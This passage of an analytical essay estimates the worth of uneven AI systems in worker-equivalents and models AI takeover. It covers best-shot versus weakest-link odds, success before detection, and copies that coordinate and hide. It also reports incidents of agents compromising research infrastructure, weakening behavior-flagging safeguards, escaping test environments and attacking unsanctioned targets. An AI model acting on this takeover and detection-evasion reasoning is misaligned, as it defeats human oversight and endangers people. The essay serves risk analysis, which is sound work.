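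For pooling to work, copies would have to recognize good work without a perfect grader. The developer would then have to merge many updates without damaging existing skills, which Patel considers harder than updating the weights for one customer. It would also have to keep out false lessons and sabotage, because an honest mistake or a hidden instruction planted by a user could spread to every copy. Dwarkesh Podcast predicts that AI systems will become more diverse as they learn from different experiences, but merging them into one model would undo some of that diversity. Safety testing would have to change too. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same.

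Pooled learning already exists in a narrow form. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, continually updates its weights based on which suggestions users accept. It can do this because it gets the same simple signal from more than 400 million requests a day. Dwarkesh Podcast noted in June that no such system had yet learned different things for different users, because one person's sessions provide too little data. In late 2026, copies can share notes, and a specialized model can learn one skill from everybody, but the reply depends on a general model that pools what its copies learn in thousands of different jobs. Patel sketches such a system, which would absorb the lessons of each successful week of work, and sets it at the end of 2027.

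### Which jobs depend on experience

The effect on q depends on how much better people get at the job. Let E be an experienced person's speed as a multiple of a newcomer's, and g the share of that improvement that a copy gets from notes and context. If a copy starts out v times as fast as a human newcomer, its value in experienced workers is

q = v × [1 + g(E − 1)] ÷ E

The table assumes that copies start four times as fast as a newcomer. The last column sets g at a quarter, close to the best result of Asawa and colleagues. Their result is only a rough guide, because they measured progress toward a maximum score rather than toward the level of experienced staff.

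| Advantage of an experienced person (E) | q with no learning | q with a quarter of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 times | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 18 times | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Missing experience matters little in the first row, which might describe proving a stated theorem, translating a standard contract or writing a small program to a clear specification. The instructions for such tasks contain nearly everything a worker needs. Missing experience also matters little when the work leaves a full written record that the next copy can read, as with a well-documented codebase. In the other rows, speed and decent notes can make up for much of what a copy doesn't know.

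The formula treats experience as a matter of speed, but the main problem with many newcomers is that they make mistakes. A new negotiator doesn't know which supplier is bluffing, and a new editor cuts the joke that regular viewers were waiting for. Working four times as fast doesn't prevent these mistakes. The lack of learning on the job is decisive where the important knowledge is hard to write down, differs between workplaces and comes from a few ambiguous results spread over months, as in managing people, running a business or leading a research group.

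## Judging whether the skill profile is evening out

Any value of q from 2026 will soon be out of date, because AI skills are improving quickly and at different speeds. People who expect AI to become less jagged may mean that the weakest skills will improve, that they will reach human level, or that the gap between the best and worst skills will shrink. The table shows three possible futures for the four-skill example. As before, 1.0 is the speed of a competent person, and the harmonic mean is the value of a copy for work that needs all four skills equally.

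| | Now | Strong skills grow fastest | All skills grow fivefold | Weakest skill catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First skill | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| Second skill | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Third skill | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Fourth skill | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best minus worst | 1.8 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Best divided by worst | 10 | 15 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.56 | 1.09 | 2.79 | 1.34 |

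If the strong skills grow fastest, every skill improves, but the gap between best and worst triples and the weakest skill stays well below human level. A copy is still worth almost twice as much as before. The gap therefore matters less for the headcount than how far the weakest necessary skill falls below human level.

### Why spread is hard to measure

When all four skills grow fivefold, the difference between best and worst also grows fivefold, but the best is still ten times the worst. The system has become more uneven if one measures by the difference, but not if one measures by the ratio. Working speeds can at least be converted into hours saved, but most skills have only test scores. Nobody knows whether going from 40% to 50% on a test is as large a gain as going from 85% to 95%, or how either compares with ten points on a different test. AI researchers have no scale on which equal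 steps mean equal gains, so they can't establish that the spread has shrunk.

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's results next to those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving out the safety tests, Sol's scores ranged from 5.5% on exploiting recent software vulnerabilities to 97.5% on a set of abstract puzzles, a gap of 92 points. Astra's ranged from 37.1% on a biology test to 100%, a gap of 63 points, so its profile is much more even when measured in percentage points.

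The odds of success give the opposite result. Sol's best odds were about 670 times its worst. Astra's best were about 1,700 times its worst, even excluding the tests on which it scored 100%, where the odds are infinite. The 1,700 figure depends on a single score of 99.9%, so it is poor evidence that Astra is more uneven. But the same set of scores can support either conclusion, depending on the measure used.

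Comparing AI with people solves only part of the problem. Morris and colleagues' measure puts every task on one scale, but its unit is the human standard deviation, which depends on how much people differ at the task. If people are all about equally good at something, a tiny lead over them counts as several standard deviations.

The other two predictions don't need such a scale, because we can tell that a score has risen, or has passed a competent person's, without knowing how much ability a point represents. They are also the predictions the headcount argument depends on.

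### Evidence that weak skills are catching up

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum, which gave similar positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks, explained about half the variation. Psychologists find a similar general factor in human test results. If a single ability drives performance on everything, any progress should also improve the weak skills.

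Epoch AI points out that the same data would appear if there were many separate abilities, customers wanted all of them, and developers worked on each one. It calls this explanation "contingent" and the other "deep". The second-largest pattern in the scores slightly favors the contingent explanation. It separates models that are good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the reverse profile. The first group consisted of Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch AI named the pattern "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

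The correlations also arise partly because the models date from different years, and a model from 2019 will trail one from 2025 on almost any test. Even perfectly correlated skills can be uneven, since two scores could rise together while one always stayed 30 points below the other. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities.

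These analyses compare models only with one another, but jaggedness is about how models compare with people. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human groups to the data and found that it needed four skill axes, because a single index could not rank people and models together. Most people solve abstract puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

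In late August 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out, the best models outscored every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. They were about level with skilled generalists on long agent tasks. They were probably better than the average person but worse than experts on abstract puzzles. These comparisons are rough, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score.

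The history of particular gaps is better evidence that weak skills catch up. GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments through turn-based games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but when the test came out earlier in 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was still doing badly on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of its poor scores to the test software, which did not preserve the model's earlier reasoning. On one game, no leading model had passed the first level under the official settings, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress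 long histories.

Astra's 99.9% in September relied on OpenAI's own system for managing context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard software. In one run, it needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, which came from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

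Other developers are not far behind. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard in December. It ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card without internet access, and learned each game only through its context and its own notes.

So a skill that people had said AI lacked went from almost nothing to human level within months. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

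Developers are also working on gaps in office skills. OpenAI gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, up from Sol's 18.1%. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that some lasting gaps may exist because training has put too little effort into them, not because AI can't close them. It also predicts that simply making models larger won't necessarily even out their skills. If that is right, weak skills catch up when developers decide to work on them and know how to train them.

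### Why gaps may persist

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in an October 2025 talk that many gaps will be hard to train away, partly because training works best where software can quickly check the answer. Her example is planning a summer for several children, with camps of different lengths and friends going to some of them. The task isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to define a score that a model could train on. METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations fits this explanation. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is also consistent with it. Marcus called the model a genuine advance but expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

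Another reason is that some jobs depend on context that nobody can paste into a prompt. A programmer can give a model an entire codebase. But one of Toner's colleagues manages research grants, a job that requires using several awkward university websites, recognizing outdated guidance and knowing whom to ask for an exception. A developer might build an AI system to do all this at Georgetown, but Toner suspects it would have to start again at the next university.

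Physical experience can matter even in jobs people do remotely. Toner's husband, a chemist, once had an adviser with decades of laboratory experience who could in theory have looked at an experiment over a video call and suggested what to change. Karnofsky's premise covers such an adviser, because the job requires only a computer, but Toner doubts that an AI without hands-on experience would do it well. She also expects gaps in AI skills to last longer where opponents try to make a system fail, as in military work, than in a laboratory where everyone wants it to succeed.

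Some of her examples are dated. In one experiment, Google's Gemini ran an online shop and blamed technical faults when a publish button didn't respond, though it had actually misclicked. OpenAI now reports that Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right place on a screen. But her argument doesn't require any particular gap to last. She accepts that AI may eventually do better than people at most or all things, but claims that different skills will arrive at very different times.

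Large differences remain in something as basic as admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate", as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Greater knowledge does not seem to stop models from guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%, and had a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. It therefore answered 12% of the questions wrong and declined 9%, which means it guessed on about 57% of those it couldn't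 answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, guessed on only 8%.

When Fable 5.2 gives an answer, it is right 87% of the time (79 out of 91). If it guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon, 99% of its answers would be right, and an employer could leave far more of them unchecked.

Developers can also reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut the rate of guessing from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The evidence fits Epoch AI's contingent world, in which one developer can largely fix a weakness while another's best model still has it. No developer leads in every area. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in four of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index, but not in coding or office work.

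Users also keep finding new gaps. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI errors as local and hard to predict. People would therefore keep finding gaps even if the total number were falling.

Uneven attention also makes the gaps more visible. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks where the best models do badly get more attention, and hardly anyone discusses a weakness once a new model has removed it. A steady supply of new failures is therefore weak evidence that the profile is not evening out. It is stronger evidence when the same kinds of failure persist, and work that needs judgment without quick feedback has been a weak point since at least Toner's talk. Even within technical work, OpenAI's agents succeed three times as often at some types of task as at others.

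### When the weakest skill reaches human level

Uneven skills can also make the headcount argument more worrying. Coey points out that a system whose worst skill matches people's will be far better than them at other skills, an idea that goes back at least to AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014). Counting each copy of such a system as one worker would give too low a number.

The four-skill example shows how large the underestimate is. If all skills grow fivefold, the fourth reaches human level and the others reach 10, 7.5 and 5 times human speed. For work that needs all four equally, a copy is then worth 2.79 workers. By Amdahl's law, it would be worth only four even if the other three skills became infinitely fast. The limit would be 100 workers if the weakest skill took up a hundredth of the work.

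This limit applies to speed. A system with superhuman mathematical ability may also prove a theorem that no number of ordinary mathematicians would have proved, in which case a count of workers is the wrong measure.

Strong skills can also compensate for weak ones. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* suggests that the best chess players probably still had better intuition than the first computer to beat them, but the computer more than made up for this by searching through moves. Go programs beat the world's best players despite a weakness that an intermediate player who knew about it could exploit. A system may therefore become able to do a dangerous task before all its skills reach human level.

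The argument from the weakest skill assumes that the strong skills will still be far ahead when developers bring the last weak skill up to human level. It also assumes that being far above human level in the strong skills is valuable, which may not hold for a task like proofreading, where the best possible result is to find every mistake.

So far the evidence favors the first two assumptions. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve famous mathematical problems while it still failed at puzzle games that ordinary people can play, and by the time Astra mastered those games, it was better than Sol at mathematics. Every model since 2023 has been above the human groups on scientific knowledge, though those tests mostly reward breadth of recall. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* forecasts that models will pass committees of experts on agent tasks by mid-2027 and top individual performers on abstract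 puzzles by mid-2028. These forecasts imply that AI will have been ahead on scientific knowledge for about five years before it is ahead on abstract puzzles. The dates are uncertain by years, and four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups differently.

Trade-offs in training could prove the argument wrong. If a developer could bring a model's judgment up to human level only by giving up much of its ability in mathematics or coding, the first full human equivalent might be fairly ordinary. Small trade-offs do exist. Artificial Analysis notes that some models have become less prone to guessing but also less accurate. Astra avoided that loss of accuracy, and no large loss of this kind has appeared in the leading models. The argument would also fail if the same few human-speed steps held back every project that matters, so that superhuman strengths added little.

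Another objection is that the first full human equivalent may arrive too late to be the decisive moment. Toner doubts that a drop-in remote worker will exist before less complete systems have transformed the world in other ways. By then, companies and governments would have had years to use those systems' strong skills, including for defense against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. She argues that uneven skills make it more urgent to develop these defensive uses early, because they may not improve automatically as AI improves elsewhere.

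## Putting the steps together: a million copies at ordinary work and in a takeover

Suppose that a developer runs a million copies of one model and gives each a job of ten linked tasks. A copy has a 46% chance of doing each task right. That was the rate at which OpenAI's agents finished two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, according to EconoTimes, so a whole job would take a person 20 to 40 hours, roughly a working week. The estimate needs some further assumptions:

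- Copies work at the same speed as people, and all tasks take equally long.
- Each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.
- A mistake in any of the ten tasks ruins the job.
- Checking takes no time.
- Somebody has already split the jobs into tasks, there are plenty of jobs, and none of them requires experience that a copy lacks.

The results are measured in error-free workers, who get every task right the first time, as few real employees do. A person who got each task right 90% of the time and never caught a mistake would count as only 0.35 of an error-free worker.

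### From 420 workers to 460,000

Without checks, a copy finishes its job correctly with probability 0.46¹⁰, or about 0.042%. A million copies therefore finish about 420 jobs correctly, the same number as 420 error-free workers. A perfect check at the end of each job would identify the correct ones but would not increase their number.

Perfect checks after every task help far more, because a copy that fails can repeat the task before anything else depends on it. Each copy needs 2.17 attempts per task on average (1 ÷ 0.46), so the million copies do as much work as 460,000 error-free workers.

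The fallible verifier from the earlier examples passes 90% of good work and 10% of bad. Out of 100 attempts at a task, it passes 41.4 of the 46 right ones and 5.4 of the 54 wrong ones, so 88.5% of the work it passes is right. With this verifier, the copies hand in as many jobs as 468,000 workers would, but only 29% of those jobs (0.885¹⁰) are free of mistakes. The correct jobs equal the output of about 137,000 workers.

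The other 71% are flawed but look finished, and nobody knows which they are. If each flawed job did as much harm as a correct one did good, the million copies would be worth about minus 193,000 workers. A second check whose mistakes were independent of the first check's would raise the correct output to the equivalent of about 327,000 workers. If copies of one model did both checks, and 4% of wrong work fooled every copy, the figure would be about 214,000.

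All these results assume that any copy can do any task if it tries often enough. Suppose instead that a fifth of tasks are impossible for every copy, and that the success rate on the rest is 57.5%, which keeps the average at 46%. Then only about 11% of the jobs (0.8¹⁰) contain no impossible task. Even with perfect checks, no number of copies can finish the other 89% without people.

They would also waste time finding out which jobs they couldn't finish. If they gave up on a task after five failures, which is roughly the best cutoff, they would finish as many jobs as 92,000 workers. But if about 144,000 error-free people did the tasks the copies couldn't do, the whole team could finish every job and would match 719,000 workers. The copies would then add 575,000 workers' worth of output. Copies that would leave most jobs unfinished on their own could therefore be very valuable to a company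 that also employs people.

### The assumptions that matter most

Checking the work task by task changes the answer most, by a factor of about 1,100. But that whole gain would disappear if the 46% meant that copies always succeeded at 46% of tasks and never at the rest. Retries would then be useless, and copies could finish only about 420 ten-task jobs in every million. The truth is somewhere between that case and one in which failures are purely random. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and if a third of tasks were impossible, copies could finish 1.7% of ten-task jobs. But METR made only a few attempts at each task, so some of those failures may have been bad luck.

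By comparison, copies that worked four times as fast would only quadruple the results, and ten times as many copies would raise them tenfold.

The success rate matters a great deal if checks are poor and much less if they are good. The table shows how many error-free workers would match the output of a million copies. It uses OpenAI's success rates for three kinds of work and again assumes that no task is impossible.

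| Success rate per task | No checks | Fallible checks | Perfect checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (code for running finished models) | 1 | 17,000 | 250,000 |
| 46% (all two-to-four-hour tasks) | 420 | 137,000 | 460,000 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 95,000 | 547,000 | 790,000 |

In March, OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23%. At that rate, and with fallible checks, the million copies would have been worth about 12,000 workers, so doubling the success rate multiplied their value by more than eleven. An objection based on unreliability can therefore become much weaker within a year, though OpenAI cautions that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

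The 46% is a weak basis for any general estimate. It comes from one company, which builds the agents it was assessing, and covers only tasks that its researchers chose to hand over. The rate could be much lower for a random sample of remote jobs and is probably much higher for formal proofs.

### Best attempts and worst attempts

In ordinary work, total output is mostly the sum of individual jobs. A firm with 137,000 correct jobs can sell them all if it can find them among the flawed ones. A takeover would depend more on its best and worst results, because a single success or failure might decide the outcome.

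The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction for public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever provides them, in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Under his weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest individual contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under his best-shot rule, it gets the largest. The best-shot rule tends to apply when anybody's effort might win a single, overwhelmingly important prize. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with a city's defense, which depends on the worst builder if the enemy attacks a single wall at its lowest point, but on the best builder if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

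More copies help when a single success is enough and hurt when a single failure can ruin the plan. If a thousand copies each have an independent 1% chance of making a decisive discovery, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.996%. If each instead has an independent 1% chance of giving away a secret plan, the chance that none of them does is 0.004%.

Both figures assume that the copies act independently. If they all behaved identically, a thousand copies would have the same 1% chance of making the discovery as a single copy, but they would keep the secret 99% of the time. Shared mistakes, which make votes and checks less useful, could therefore make a conspiracy of copies easier to hide. However, copies that see different information will not behave identically.

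A takeover attempt would probably combine both kinds of effort. Let a be the chance that an attempt succeeds decisively, and b the chance that it fails in a way that alerts people who can stop all further attempts. If copies keep trying until one or the other happens, the chance that success comes first is

a ÷ (a + b)

If a is 1% and b is 5%, the chance of success cannot exceed one in six, however many attempts are made. Ten attempts would give an 8% chance and a hundred would give nearly 17%. Doubling a or halving b would raise the limit to 29%, so once there are enough copies for a hundred attempts, more skill or stealth would help much more than additional copies.

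Unlike employees, copies planning a takeover could choose their job. In the example with a fifth of tasks impossible, a plan of ten tasks has an 11% chance of avoiding all the impossible ones. With 20 unrelated plans, the chance that at least one would avoid them all is about 90%. But real plans would overlap heavily, because nearly all of them would require good judgment over a long period and an understanding of how people will react. A lasting weakness in either could spoil the whole set. The copies would also have to recognize the workable plan without trying out the others.

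The people defending against such an attempt have weak links too. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a conflict in which the defender has to hold every front and the attacker has to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if defense has the advantage on each. The risk of failure compounds across fronts as it does for agents across the steps of a long job. If defenders hold any given front 99% of the time, for example, they hold all of a hundred fronts only 37% of the time.

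A takeover differs somewhat from this kind of contest, because breaking into one company does not give an attacker control of a country, and a visible break-in prompts others to strengthen their defenses. To overpower humanity, copies would have to win on many fronts and then hold what they had won. Defenders can also use AI. In Varian's simple model of an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of costs to benefits. Cheap copies reduce the cost of effort on both sides, so they don't automatically favor the attacker.

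### One skill far ahead of the others

Computer security provides the best recent evidence that an uneven system can be formidable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and the institute had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive said they had expected the test to last a lot longer.

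Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favored the models: their cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not show how the models would perform with safeguards on, as in public use. Twelve successes out of twelve are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

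The missing security team is especially important here because the model lost only time when a step failed, so it could keep trying until something worked. Alert defenders might have ended the run after one clumsy step. The test therefore shows how well the models do when only their best attempt counts, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would do if one bad attempt could end the run.

Even with these conditions, the result is striking given GPT-6.2 Astra's failures at Epoch AI's office tasks and in Andon Labs' online businesses. Its hacking was already a reason to worry when it was not yet a competent office worker.

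Average scores can hide this kind of danger, because an attacker may need only one success. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulated attack, which the AI Security Institute estimated would take people 20 hours. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, but it completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts.

### Unreliability as protection and warning

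The argument for taking comfort from unreliability is that copies would make ordinary errors in a takeover too. If the takeover needed many linked steps, they would have many chances to fail, and they could not ask people to repair the damage. They would have no dependable way to test a secret strategy before using it, and a failed attempt would leave people better prepared for the next one. If Naam is right that agents are far less capable at messy real work than benchmark forecasts suggest, they should also be worse at a messy conflict than their test scores imply.

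Failures can also serve as a warning. If AI systems make attempts that each succeed with probability p, and every failure is visible, the average number of failures before the first success is

(1 − p) ÷ p

At a success rate of 1%, people would see 99 failures on average. At 46% they would see about one, and at 90% they would usually see none.

Some warnings have already led to action. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In October it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. EconoTimes reports that California has since sued the company, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing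 environments. None of this was a takeover attempt, but it alerted regulators and other developers while the systems were still making obvious mistakes.

There are good reasons not to rely on such warnings. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could always act on them in time. He compares hostile AI systems to a population on the edge of revolt, whose members mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to win together. In his scenario, scattered incidents occur, but the world keeps using AI because it is so useful.

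For this strategy to work, the copies would have to know when they were likely to succeed. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests on research problems, agents were not getting noticeably better even at spotting their own wrong answers. Overconfident copies might act too early and give themselves away. Developers would remove that protection if they made models better at judging their own chances, which they have a strong commercial reason to do.

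The period of visible failures may also be short. On the institute's hardest network, one model failed every time and its successor succeeded every time. And people do not always fix a problem once they know about it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes several recent incidents in which AI systems were asked only to complete a security test but carried out unauthorized cyber activity, including against real targets. In later simulations, with its protective filters off, GPT-6 Astra did this more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

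### Dangerous before it is a full worker

The opposite conclusion is that uneven AI could become dangerous well before a copy is worth one worker. Coey suggests judging a system by its best performance where one success is enough, and by its worst where one failure could be catastrophic. His example of a dangerous system is one that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging whether the person asking means harm. Such a system might fail at most office jobs. Its poor judgment makes it more dangerous, because it would help people whom a system with better judgment would refuse.

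This argument is strongest for damage that requires one or two skills, and weaker for taking and keeping control of a society. A takeover would also involve holding resources, dealing with people and responding to surprises for months or years. Agents lacked similar abilities in Epoch AI's tests and Andon Labs' businesses, and a model that succeeds at hacking may still lack them.

People might supply the skills the copies lack, though. In the worked example, the copies needed 144,000 people because each job had its own tasks that the AI could not do. If the copies were instead weak at a few decisions that affect all of them, such as which goal to pursue or when to act, one capable person could make those decisions for all million copies. The small group of human allies in Karnofsky's scenario could not do a fifth of the work, but it might be able to make these decisions. A person who wanted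 power could also start a takeover attempt, even if the AI had no hostile aims of its own.
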